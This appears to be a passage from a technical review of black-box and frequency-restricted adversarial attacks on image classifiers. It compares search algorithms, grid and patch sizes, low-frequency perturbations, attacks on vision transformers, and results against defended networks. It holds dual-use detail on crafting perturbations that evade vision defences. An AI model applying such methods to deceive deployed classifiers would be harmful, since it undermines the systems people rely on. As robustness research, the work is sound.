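Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) seem to disagree with Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that networks are robust to high frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, they found a normally trained ResNet-50 highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. But their ImageNet map shows only the central 63×63 frequencies, which reach 31 cycles per image out of a possible 112, so those high frequencies may lie mostly outside it. Within the map, waves with an ℓ2 length of 15.7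 could reduce accuracy from 76% to below 30%.

Classifiers respond weakly to the lowest frequencies, which limits how coarse a useful restriction can be. The boundary measurements by Liu, Zhang and colleagues show the same limit, since changing all pixels uniformly did hardly better than Gaussian noise.

### Low frequencies against other spaces of the same size

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether fewer dimensions alone could explain why restricted attacks do well. They compared four sets of cosine waves with equal numbers of coefficients: the lowest frequencies, a middle band, the highest frequencies and a random selection. They varied the number from 32×32 to 256×256 per colour channel on 299×299 images. At 128×128, each set contained about 18% of the coefficients.

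The comparison used a white-box attack that follows the gradient with momentum, under an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. On 1,000 images, the low frequencies always beat the other three sets. All four sets had the same number of dimensions, so the choice of frequencies must account for the difference. This agrees with the finding that random projections did not improve NES.

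"Low" covers a wide range of frequencies in this experiment. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, the low set with 128×128 coefficients reaches about 64 cycles per image. The middle band begins at about 95 cycles along at least one axis. The low set therefore probably includes most of what Tsuzuku and Sato call the middle frequencies, so the two results don't conflict.

On NASNet, an undefended network, the low-frequency attack did worse than the same attack without the frequency restriction. The restriction also did not improve transfer between undefended networks, where the attacker builds a perturbation on one network and uses it on another. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the restriction does not help against undefended networks.

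That conclusion applies to attackers who have gradients, because a restriction can only remove options for them. A black-box attacker can still use fewer queries with the restriction, as Guo and colleagues did on ResNet-50, which was also undefended.

### Photographs and filters as explanations

Guo and colleagues suggest that networks respond to low frequencies because photographs hold most of their content there. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) provide some support in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks on images from which they had randomly removed part of one frequency band, then tested them on normal images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 35% on ImageNet. The drop was only about 10% on Tiny ImageNet, which has smaller pictures and fewer classes, and 2% on CIFAR-10, which has 32×32 images in ten classes.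 Removing most of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10.

Networks can also learn from fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. A network reached 50% accuracy using only high frequencies, which people can hardly see in the filtered images. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the photographs looked like blobs of colour.

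Networks respond least at the very lowest frequencies, where photographs vary most, so the argument from image content, taken literally, also predicts the wrong peak. One likely reason for the weak response is that lighting and exposure change between pictures without changing the label, so the network learns to ignore them during training. A perturbation of fixed size is also small compared with the natural variation at those frequencies. The most damaging waves would then be slow enough to resemble parts of objects but too fast to pass for a change in lighting.

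A different explanation is that convolution and pooling average out fine noise. The average of 64 independent values of +ε or −ε typically has a magnitude of about ε/8, while the average over an 8×8 block whose pixels all share one of those values has the full magnitude ε. A network that averages many neighbouring pixels would suppress pixel noise and preserve block noise.

But a convolutional filter doesn't have to average. A filter whose weights alternate between positive and negative cancels a uniform block and responds strongly to a fine pattern. The architecture permits both kinds of filter, and training determines which ones the network uses. Tsuzuku and Sato's theorem also leaves open which frequencies are the most damaging.

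### Other datasets, other frequencies

The frequencies a classifier is most sensitive to can depend heavily on the dataset it was trained on. Maiya and colleagues took the gradient of each network's highest score with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT and averaged over many images. The result was weighted towards high frequencies for normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, but towards low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. Attacks confined to one frequency at a time showed the same pattern, with high frequencies more damaging on CIFAR-10.

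Other work finds a less extreme contrast. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while those trained on Tiny ImageNet are much more sensitive to low ones. Findings on universal perturbations also conflict. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites a study in which the successful perturbations were mostly high-frequency, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato found mostly low and middle frequencies in published universal perturbations for six ImageNet networks. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the literature as contradictory.

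Part of the dispute comes from "high frequency" meaning different things at different image sizes. A 32×32 image can't contain a wave of more than 16 cycles per image. On a 224×224 photograph, 16 cycles is a low frequency, only slightly above the limit of the r = 1/8 corner. A wave that counts as high-frequency on CIFAR-10 may therefore be about as large, relative to the object, as one that counts as low-frequency on ImageNet. Image size can't explain the whole dispute, since Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour when they changed it and attribute the difference to the dataset.

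In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measure the gradient more directly. They average it over the colour channels, apply the Fourier transform and add up the squared strengths in rings around the zero frequency. Each ring contains waves of about the same frequency in all directions. Each ring's share of the total, averaged over 1,000 images, depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Normally trained ImageNet networks were generally sensitive to a wide range of frequencies.

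Searching the low frequencies can help even when the gradient is spread over many frequencies, because inner rings contain far fewer waves than outer rings. Suppose, for illustration, that 112 rings each held the same share of the gradient's squared length. The innermost 14 would hold one eighth of it but only about 1/64 of the waves, so each of their waves would hold eight times the average. Random noise confined to those waves would typically change the loss 2.8 times as much as noise of the same length spread over all the rings.

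A low-frequency restriction loses its advantage if every individual wave contributes equally to the perturbation's strength. Yin and colleagues found that white-box perturbations for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network were roughly uniform in strength across frequencies. The restriction may therefore save far fewer queries on such a network than on one trained on ImageNet.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

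Adversarial training adds perturbed images to a network's training data, recomputing the perturbations as the network changes. Yin and colleagues used noise at different frequencies to test a CIFAR-10 network trained this way and another trained on images with Gaussian noise. Both were much more robust than a normal network at high frequencies, but less robust at the lowest ones. When the noise contained only the few lowest frequencies, the normal network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. Of the two methods, they tested only Gaussian noise training on ImageNet, where it showed the same trade-off.

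Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in defended ImageNet networks. Their main target was an Inception-ResNet trained on perturbations from several networks. Low-frequency attacks succeeded about as often on this network as on the undefended NASNet, while unrestricted attacks did much worse on it than on NASNet. Restricting the attack to low frequencies therefore helped with a single step, and with ten steps when the attack was targeted. With ten steps and no target class, the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently, and the restriction gave no advantage.

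They also tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each processes the image, for example with a trained denoiser, random resizing or median smoothing, before the same defended network classifies it. These steps added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations, and the winning denoiser added none. However, at 16/255, people could see the smooth pattern added to the picture, though they could still recognise the subject.

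Maiya and colleagues report a better result for adversarial training. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, it made networks more robust at all frequencies, although the overall pattern of sensitivity stayed the same. They used a bound of 4/255, a quarter of the one in Sharma and colleagues' untargeted tests, and generated the training perturbations on the network being trained. Either difference could explain why the defence worked better at low frequencies.

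Sharma and colleagues leave open whether low-frequency perturbations are inherently hard to defend against or adversarial training produces too few of them. Maiya and colleagues' further experiments support the second explanation. They trained networks against perturbations confined to one frequency or band, and each network, including those trained on low frequencies, resisted attacks at the frequencies it had been trained on. But training on low frequencies protected against a narrower range of frequencies than training on middle or high ones, so a defender can't simply replace ordinary adversarial training with a low-frequency version.

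### Vision transformers

*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) introduces AdvViT, a label-only attack designed around the patches that a vision transformer processes. AdvViT divides the image into 16×16-pixel patches, applies the DCT to each, and changes only the 3×3 block of lowest-frequency coefficients in each colour channel. This leaves 5,292 values to change in a 224×224 image. AdvViT makes larger changes in patches with more variation, where people are less likely to notice them.

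The search method is Sign-OPT or an improved version, Sign-OPT+. The table shows how often each attack found a perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 5, on 100 ImageNet images. DeiT and Swin are families of vision transformers.

| Network | Sign-OPT | AdvViT with Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT+ | AdvViT with Sign-OPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| VGG-16 | 85% | 66% | 82% | 75% |
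| DeiT-T | 24% | 67% | 68% | 84% |
| DeiT-S | 11% | 47% | 45% | 72% |
| DeiT-B | 21% | 48% | 46% | 60% |
| Swin-T | 22% | 44% | 53% | 70% |
| Swin-S | 16% | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| Swin-B | 18% | 34% | 31% | 50% |

AdvViT improved the success rate on every transformer except Swin-S with Sign-OPT+, and lowered it on both convolutional networks. The tight norm bound of 5 may explain why ResNet-50 showed no gain, since low-frequency Fourier waves added almost nothing to Sign-OPT on that network under the same bound. The bound doesn't explain why the transformers responded so differently.

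Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to the match between the attack's patches and the transformer's, but their evidence is thin. On DeiT-T, 16-pixel patches gave an average perturbation length of 3.18, compared with 3.65 for 8-pixel and 3.70 for 20-pixel patches. All three tests were meant to keep 3/16 of the frequencies along each axis, but for an 8-pixel patch that is 1.5 frequencies, so rounding must have changed the number of free values. AdvViT also helped on Swin, which starts from 4×4-pixel patches. Coarse perturbations may work well on transformers whether or not they line up with the patches, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this with low-frequency waves that span the whole image.

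Their ablation, a test that removes parts of the attack, overstates the benefit of low frequencies. The version without a frequency restriction has exactly the same success rates as a DCT version of plain Sign-OPT, while the restricted versions appear to use the stronger Sign-OPT+. On DeiT-S, the success rate rises from 13% without the restriction to 63% with it, but some of that increase probably comes from the better optimiser.

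They also conclude that transformers are more robust than some convolutional networks but not all. If an attacker used the best of the eight tested attacks on each network, the success rate would range from 50% to 84% on the transformers, compared with 70% on ResNet-50 and 85% on VGG-16.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results on CLIP also suggest that transformers are vulnerable to coarse perturbations, although the attack changed both the starting pattern and how pixels were grouped.

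## How the best size depends on the search algorithm and the network

The best tile size may depend on the search method. Willmott and colleagues ran universal attacks on five ImageNet networks, keeping the networks, photographs and norm bound the same across search methods. The best repeated patch was 3 pixels wide (27 free values) when they searched with CMA-ES and 8 pixels wide (192 free values) when they estimated gradients.

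### One query or two per photograph

Both attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The CMA-ES attack used one query for each of 40,000 photographs, and the gradient attack used two. Willmott and colleagues tested the finished perturbation on 10,000 other photographs, leaving out those that the network already misclassified. Each figure is the median success rate of five attacks.

| Network | CMA-ES, 3-pixel patch | Gradient estimates, 8-pixel patch |
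|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

The gradient attack did better on every network except DenseNet-161, with by far the largest gap on Inception v3. The CMA-ES results for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are both 67.45%, which may be a copying error.

Willmott and colleagues chose the patch sizes by grid search but used the same two sizes on all five networks. They don't report success rates for the sizes they rejected. A different patch size might have worked better on Inception v3, and an 8-pixel patch might have been only slightly worse than the chosen size with CMA-ES.

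The best sizes may differ because the methods have different amounts to learn. CMA-ES fits a full covariance matrix, which has 378 free entries for 27 values and 18,528 for 192. It tried 150 patches per generation and tested each on one photograph, so the 40,000 photographs lasted about 266 generations. The gradient attack has no matrix to fit. It tested each direction on ten photographs, which gives 4,000 measured slopes, or about 21 for each of the 192 values.

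Noise is another possible reason. The loss depends on the photograph as well as on the patch, and can be written roughly as

L(x, δ) = a(x) + e(x, δ),

where a(x) is the loss without any patch and e(x, δ) is the patch's effect. CMA-ES tests each patch on a different photograph, so differences in a(x) affect its ranking. The gradient attack queries the same photograph with two slightly different patches and subtracts the results, which removes a(x). It also keeps the size of the difference, whereas CMA-ES uses only the ranking.

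On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both attacks used a patch of 7×7 pixels, or 49 values.

| Images queried | CMA-ES, one query each | Gradient estimates, two queries each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 49.9% | 89.2% |
| 60,000 | 83.6% | 90.3% |

CMA-ES completes only three generations with 500 images, but with 60,000 it comes within 7 percentage points of the gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks used 4×4 patches and 50,000 images, the gap was less than 2 points. So at around 50 dimensions, CMA-ES can mostly make up for its noisier feedback if it has enough images.

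### The sizes used by other searches

The table lists the sizes used in several attacks on ImageNet networks and gives the search dimensions for 224×224-pixel images. The first two budgets are for an entire universal attack, and the others are for attacking a single image.

| Search | Restriction | Size | Search dimension | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, universal | Repeated patch | 3×3 pixels | 27 | 40,000 |
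| Gradient estimates, universal | Repeated patch | 8×8 pixels | 192 | 80,000 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Blocks or Fourier waves | 5×5 to 18×18 values per channel | 75 to 972 | 1,000 |
| Boundary attack | Cosine waves | r from 1/32 to 1/4, chosen per image | 147 to 9,408 | 30,000 |
| Evolution strategies | Blocks | 30×30 or 50×50 per channel | 2,700 or 7,500 | 10,000 |
| NES, targeted | Cosine waves | r = 1/2 | 37,632 | 100,000 |

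Among the attacks on single images, those with larger budgets tend to search larger spaces, but the pattern is loose because the attacks also differ in their feedback and goals. The sizes in the table are not all optimal. Shukla and colleagues tuned the size for Bayesian optimisation on a small validation set, but their detailed comparisons on ResNet-50 use 18×18 values, the largest size they searched, so a larger grid might have worked better.

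Guo and colleagues chose r = 1/2 for NES "for simplicity", after finding that the attack wasn't very sensitive to r. The rough estimates above put the captured gradient share at about 0.8 for r = 1/2 and 0.4 for r = 1/8, which makes α²/m eight times as large at r = 1/8. The attack should then need only about a third as many steps there, so its low sensitivity to r is surprising. Guo and colleagues don't report results for other ratios, so the size of the discrepancy is unknown. The estimate for r = 1/8 also comes from an untargeted attack and may be too high for a targeted one.

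### Choosing the frequency ratio for each image

In the boundary attack, r mattered much more. Guo and colleagues reasoned that different images may have adversarial perturbations at different frequencies, so they selected r separately for each image with Hyperband, a method for choosing settings that stops bad trials early. They started several runs of the attack on the image for each of r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, then stopped the less successful half every 500 rounds until only one ratio was left.

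Guo and colleagues also ran the attack with r fixed and averaged the squared error over 1,000 images. At the higher ratios, the error fell quickly for about 2,500 rounds and then stalled. At the lower ratios, it fell more slowly but eventually reached a low value. With Hyperband, the error fell quickly at first and kept falling.

The boundary attack draws every sideways step at random, so in a larger space it may stop finding useful steps long before it reaches the smallest perturbation available. It may therefore end with a larger error than in a smaller space, even though the larger space contains every perturbation of the smaller one and should allow a smaller final error.

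Part of Hyperband's advantage may be luck, because keeping the best of several random runs would help even if they all used the same r. It's unclear whether the published query counts include the discarded runs. Guo and colleagues equate 30,000 queries with 30,000 rounds, which suggests that they count only the surviving run. In that case, the median attack of 1,128 rounds would have used at least 3,128 queries, from four runs for the first 500 rounds, two for the next 500 and one for the last 128, compared with 4,020 for the attack with pixel noise. But they also describe the procedure as stopping when the total number of queries reaches the budget, and that total would include every run.

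### Thirty or fifty blocks per side

Meunier and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of sizes across search algorithms. They ran each search with 30 and 50 "tiles". These numbers almost certainly count blocks per side, because neither is a square and the series of tile numbers for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, ends at 32. The table covers untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries.

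| Search | Success, 30 per side | Success, 50 per side | Mean queries, 30 | Mean queries, 50 | Median queries, 30 | Median queries, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy steps | 95.2% | 97.3% | 466 | 510 | 60 | 63 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 97.2% | 98.7% | 533 | 623 | 189 | 191 |
| Full CMA-ES | 98.9% | 99.2% | 589 | 630 | 232 | 259 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, values ±ε only | 97.7% | 97.4% | 424 | 485 | 20 | 38 |
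| Bandit | 95.3% | 95.1% | 1,007 | 995 | 269 | 249 |
| Differential evolution | 78.8% | 76.0% | 756 | 699 | 159 | 149 |
| Powell's method | 14.4% | 7.3% | 4,889 | 4,578 | 5,332 | 4,076 |
| Random search | 37.9% | 38.2% | 568 | 527 | 6 | 5 |

The first three searches succeeded more often with the finer grid but used more queries on average. The version limited to ±ε, which learns a probability of choosing +ε for each value, succeeded slightly less often with the finer grid and used slightly more queries. The grid made almost no difference to the bandit attack. Powell's method searches along one direction at a time, and its start-up phase needs queries in proportion to the number of values. Its success rate halved with the finer grid.

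The mean query count covers only successful attacks, so it can rise with a finer grid even if no image becomes harder to attack. The images solved only with the finer grid are probably difficult ones, which would raise the mean. For diagonal CMA-ES, they would account for the whole increase from 533 to 623 if they took about 6,500 queries each and the other images took as many as before. For full CMA-ES, they would have to average about 14,000 queries to account for the whole increase, which is more than the budget allows. So full CMA-ES must have needed extra queries with the finer grid on images it could solve with either one.

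The comparison also depends on the loss function. When Meunier and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the probabilities of the correct label and the most probable wrong label, the Cauchy strategy used slightly fewer queries with the finer grid (347 against 353). Mean queries for the three versions of CMA-ES rose by 3% to 9%, and the success rate never improved by more than 1.6 points.

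The finer grid helped much less on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Full CMA-ES succeeded on at least 99.9% of images with either grid, but the finer one raised its mean from 256 to 270 queries on ResNet-50 and from 176 to 219 on VGG-16. Diagonal CMA-ES went from 263 to 373 queries on ResNet-50, while its success rate rose from 99.0% to 99.9%. Only the Cauchy strategy on VGG-16 became faster, going from 86 to 67 queries. For these two networks, the coarser grid is therefore the better choice for an attacker who mainly wants to save queries, except when using the Cauchy strategy on VGG-16. On Inception v3, the finer grid increases success more.

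These results also cast doubt on the idea that Willmott and colleagues' patches were small because of the size of the covariance matrix. With 50 blocks per side, the matrix has about 28 million free entries. The median attack took 259 queries, or roughly nine generations with the standard population of 30, so CMA-ES can hardly have learned the matrix by then. It can still succeed because it also moves the mean of its distribution and adjusts the step size. In an attack on one image, repeating a query gives the same loss, so the rankings contain no noise from changing photographs. Noise therefore seems a more likely reason for the 3-pixel patch than matrix size.

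### Different searches on one grid

In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) kept the grid at 32×32 blocks and changed only the search algorithm. The table shows the success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with up to 10,000 queries.

| ℓ∞ bound | (1+1) strategy | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% |
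| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |

At the loosest bound, random starting patterns often succeed before the search improves them, so the methods differ little. CMA-ES successfully attacks nearly four times as many images as the (1+1) strategy at the tightest bound. Qiu and colleagues tested only one grid size, so their results don't show whether the weaker searches would have done better with fewer blocks.

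Implementation details can affect the success rate more than a small change in grid size. Meunier and colleagues' (1+1) strategy succeeded on 99.6% of images on ResNet-50 with a 30×30 grid. Under the same norm bound and budget, Qiu and colleagues' version succeeded on 70.7% with a 32×32 grid. Meunier and colleagues drew Cauchy steps and used a smooth function to keep the values within the bound, while Qiu and colleagues clipped the values. These choices probably account for most of the difference in success rate. The best grid size for one version of an algorithm may not be best for another version with the same name.

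### Random noise and a long search

For random block noise, Meunier and colleagues found the same best number of blocks on all three networks. In the results above, the better grid depended on the search and the network. These findings are compatible because random noise and a long search benefit from different properties of the blocks.

Under the linear approximation, random signs typically change the loss by ε · √(Σ Gⱼ²), where Gⱼ is the sum of the gradient values in block j. The best possible signs change it by ε · Σ |Gⱼ|.

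Suppose the attacker splits one block into four. If the gradient is uniform inside the block, each quarter has a sum of Gⱼ/4. The best possible effect of the four quarters is still ε|Gⱼ|, but the typical effect of random signs falls to ε|Gⱼ|/2. If the gradient changes sign inside the block, the quarters allow a larger effect than the whole block. Splitting therefore never reduces the best possible effect, but it weakens random noise wherever neighbouring gradient values agree.

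An attacker with unlimited queries would thus choose single pixels, while an attacker with a single query would choose the block size that works best for noise. Most attacks fall between these extremes. On VGG-16, many images need only a few queries, so the coarse grid that suits random noise is close to the best choice. On Inception v3, more images require the attacker to get many signs right. The random search in the table above learns no signs, and its success rate was almost the same with 30 and 50 blocks per side.

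### Filters, resolution and transformer patches

A network's filters might determine the best size. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues) analyses how a small local change affects the first convolutional layer. The change can have its largest possible effect on a filter's output at a given position only if it covers every pixel the filter uses there. The paper proves that, among regions of equal area, those closest to a square contain the most positions where the filter fits entirely inside. With 36 pixels to change, a 3×3 filter fits at 16 positions in a 6×6 square, 14 in a 4×9 rectangle and none in a 2×18 strip.

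The proof favours squares over long rectangles but doesn't give a best size, since a larger square always contains more positions. It also uses an upper bound that adds up the absolute values of the filter's weights. A constant square often can't reach this bound because the filter's positive and negative weights partly cancel.

The experiments don't show a strong effect of filter size either. ResNet-50 begins with 7×7 filters and VGG-16 with 3×3 filters, yet the same number of blocks worked best for random noise on both. Later layers combine the outputs of many filters and respond to much larger areas, so the filter size in the first layer may matter little.

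In Willmott and colleagues' CMA-ES attacks, the useful search dimension apparently did not grow with image size. They used 49 free values on MNIST, 48 on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet, although an ImageNet image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST image.

There is less evidence for transformers. AdvViT worked best with 16-pixel patches on DeiT-T, but this may be due to the number of free values, which changed with the patch size.

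### Defended networks

Training can change which patterns work even when the architecture stays the same. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who can't query the target and has no surrogate network or training data. The attacker draws a pattern of twelve concentric circles by hand and repeats it across the image. The attack blurs the original photograph, adds the fine detail of the circles and clips the result to the norm bound.

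On ten normally trained ImageNet networks, the attack's average success rate rose quickly as the number of copies grew from one to 4×4, then levelled off. With 6×6 copies and an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, it was 88.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that even smaller copies do worse because shrinking the drawing blurs its lines.

For defended networks, they used larger copies, citing earlier evidence that low frequencies work better there:

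| Networks | Copies of the pattern | Success | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained (average of ten) | 6×6 | 88.7% | 0% by selection |
| Trained on perturbations from several networks | 2×2 | 47.7% to 61.9% | 0.8% to 3.1% |
| Feature-denoising networks | 1×1 | 13.6% to 20.7% | 8.7% to 14.5% |

This attack doesn't search for anything, so the number of copies sets the scale of a fixed drawing. On a 300-pixel image, the circles are about 2 pixels apart with 6×6 copies, 6 with 2×2 and 12.5 with a single copy. The best scale is larger for networks trained on perturbations from several other networks, which agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks get past this kind of defence.

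The result for the feature-denoising networks, which filter noise out of their internal representations, is little evidence about the best size, because the attack raised their error by only 5 to 6 points even at the chosen scale. Zhang and colleagues also chose that scale with knowledge of the defence, which a real attacker who can't query the network might not have.

Meunier and colleagues tested a WideResNet trained on adversarial images from CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/256 and a limit of 20,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, with the mean number of queries in brackets.

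| Search | 10 blocks per side | 20 blocks per side | 32 per side (every pixel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy steps | 29.5% (429) | 30.5% (902) | 31.7% (1,865) |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 30.5% (395) | 31.3% (624) | 34.7% (1,379) |
| Full CMA-ES | 30.4% (363) | 40.2% (1,676) | 40.2% (2,311) |
| Bandit | 29.1% (1,429) | 33.8% (1,802) | 34.8% (1,993) |

No search had a higher success rate with blocks than with separate pixels, though full CMA-ES matched its separate-pixel rate with 20 blocks per side and used fewer queries. With 10 blocks per side, the four searches had almost the same success rate, which suggests that the coarse grid was limiting them. Only full CMA-ES did much better with a finer grid.

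A white-box gradient attack with 20 steps succeeded on 36% of the images, fewer than full CMA-ES, so it missed some successful perturbations within the norm bound. Meunier and colleagues didn't run the same comparison on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. The preference for fine grids could therefore come from the training or from the small images, on which each block already covers about a tenth of the width when there are 10 blocks per side.

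### Changing the size during the search

An attacker can start with large blocks and switch to smaller ones later instead of choosing one size. Moon, An and Song (2019) used this approach in what Meunier and colleagues call the parsimonious attack. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the attacker divides the image into a coarse grid, sets each block to +ε or −ε, and improves the signs by local search. The attacker then refines the grid and continues from the current pattern.

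The coarse stages add relatively few queries. If testing each block takes one query, one pass over a 224×224 colour image takes 147 queries with 32-pixel blocks, 588 with 16-pixel blocks, 2,352 with 8-pixel blocks and 9,408 with 4-pixel blocks. The first three passes together use about a third as many queries as the last. The attack may succeed on easy images before it reaches the fine grid, which can still help with difficult ones.

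In Meunier and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, however, this attack did no better overall than full CMA-ES with 50 blocks per side. It succeeded on 98.4% of images, with a median of 222 queries and a mean of 702, while full CMA-ES succeeded on 99.2%, with a median of 259 and a mean of 630. On the defended CIFAR-10 network, it did slightly better than any fixed grid, with 42% success and a mean of 1,130 queries. The attacks also use different search methods, so neither comparison isolates the effect of refining the grid.

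Square Attack, a score-based attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, perturbs squares that shrink on a fixed schedule and are not tied to a grid. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in every colour channel. In each round it picks a square at a random position, sets each channel in it to the original value plus or minus ε, and keeps the change if the loss improves. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds. If the first square covered 5% of a 224×224 image, its side would be 50 pixels at the start, 18 after 200 rounds, 13 after 1,000 and 3 after 8,000.

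The square's size works like a step size here. Each step changes one uniform square, but the sum of many overlapping squares isn't confined to a coarse grid, so the attack can make large, coarse changes early and still make fine ones later. The starting stripes couldn't be made from constant blocks several pixels wide, and they contain high frequencies across the image, yet Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to such stripes.

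Squares in which every pixel had its own random sign did worse than squares with one sign per channel, so coherent changes help even when the attack alters only a small area at a time.

On ImageNet, Square Attack used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than an attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly that refines a fixed grid. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to Square Attack's freedom to place squares anywhere, but the two attacks also differ in their starting patterns and their rules for choosing changes.

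For the boundary attack, the reverse order might be best, starting with a large space and then shrinking it. When Guo and colleagues kept the ratio r fixed, higher values gave faster progress at first and lower values did better later. They didn't test shrinking the space, because Hyperband keeps each run at the same ratio throughout.

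## When targeted attacks fail in a restricted space

Willmott and colleagues used a repeated 3×3-pixel patch, which has only 27 free values, to change more than 60% of the labels on four of five ImageNet networks. But small patches generally failed when the goal was to give every photograph the same chosen label.

A targeted attack in a restricted space can fail because the space contains no perturbation that produces the target label within the norm bound, or because the attacker runs out of queries before finding one. In the first case, extra queries can't help, and the attacker needs a larger space or a looser norm bound. In the second, the search may do better in a smaller space.

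### Spaces with no solution

In the extreme case, the restricted space is at right angles to the gradient. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) point out in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that no perturbation in such a space, whatever its size, brings the image closer to the decision boundary. This is exactly true for a linear classifier, but if the boundary curves, a large perturbation may still cross it.

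They call a space "adversarially viable" if it is sufficiently aligned with the gradient on most images. More precisely, the part of the gradient inside the space must have at least α times the gradient's full length on at least a share 1 − δ of the images. The best attack in that space then has a success rate of roughly at least

P(margin ≤ ᾱε) − δ − γ.

The margin, which is the classifier's score divided by the length of its gradient, approximates the distance to the boundary. The factor ᾱ depends on α and the classifier's smoothness, ε is the ℓ2 bound, and γ is the share of images with weak gradients. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because a larger space is usually better aligned.

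Exact right angles are unlikely to occur by chance. By a lemma in the same paper, a random 27-dimensional subspace of a 150,528-dimensional image space has at least a 93% probability of reaching half its expected alignment or more. But the expected alignment is only 0.013, and at that value a perturbation in the subspace must be about 75 times as long as the shortest one in the full space. So in practice, the more likely cause of failure in a restricted space is that the perturbations it requires are too large for the norm bound.

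Dohmatob and colleagues analyse classifiers with two labels. A targeted attack on ImageNet fits this setting if the target class is treated as one label and the other 999 classes together as the second. Each target then has its own gradient, so the same restricted space can work well for one target and be nearly useless for another.

### The largest change a repeated patch can make

For a linear classifier, the effect of repeating a patch is easy to calculate. Let w be the gradient of the target label's score minus the current label's score, and let M be the current label's lead. Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, the attacker does best by moving every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This reduces the lead by

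ε · Σ |wᵢ|.

Now suppose the perturbation consists of R copies of a patch. Each value in the patch changes R values of the image, so its effect depends on the sum of their weights:

Wⱼ = Σᵣ wⱼᵣ,

where r runs over the copies. The largest possible reduction in the lead is

ε · Σ |Wⱼ|,

where j runs over the values in the patch. If this is less than M, no patch of that size can put the target ahead of the current label. Godfrey and colleagues prove the general version. For any linear map that preserves the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest bound at which the two scores become equal is M / Σ|Wⱼ|.

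Positive and negative weights partly cancel in Wⱼ, as gradient values do within a constant block. If the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, a sum of R weights is typically √R times as large as a single weight, rather than R times, so repeating a patch R times divides the reachable change by √R.

A patch l pixels wide fits into a 224-pixel image about (224/l)² times, so the attacker is left with l/224 of the full change. This fraction is 1/75 for a 3-pixel patch, 1/28 for 8 pixels and 1/7 for 32 pixels.

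Real networks probably lose less than this from repetition. If the weights at corresponding pixels share a common component, its contributions add up across the copies instead of cancelling. With 784 copies, a shared component 1/28 as large as the random part contributes as much to the total as the random part does. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so some shared component is plausible.

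The untargeted results also suggest that the signs agree to some extent. If the signs were random, a bound of 0.05 on a 3-pixel patch would be equivalent to a full-space bound of about 0.0007, or a sixth of one brightness level. It would be surprising if such a small change altered the classifier's label for most photographs.

### One chosen label among 999

With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels overtakes the correct one, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the target label scores higher than all the others. A perturbation that raises the target above the correct label can still fail, because it may raise the scores of some of the other 998 labels even more.

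As an invented example, suppose that a full-space perturbation with a bound of 0.05 could change the difference between any two scores by 280 points. The nearest wrong label is 3 points behind the correct one, and the target is 15 points behind. With random signs, repeated patches would have these effects:

| Patch width in pixels | Copies | Reachable change | Nearest wrong label | Target label |
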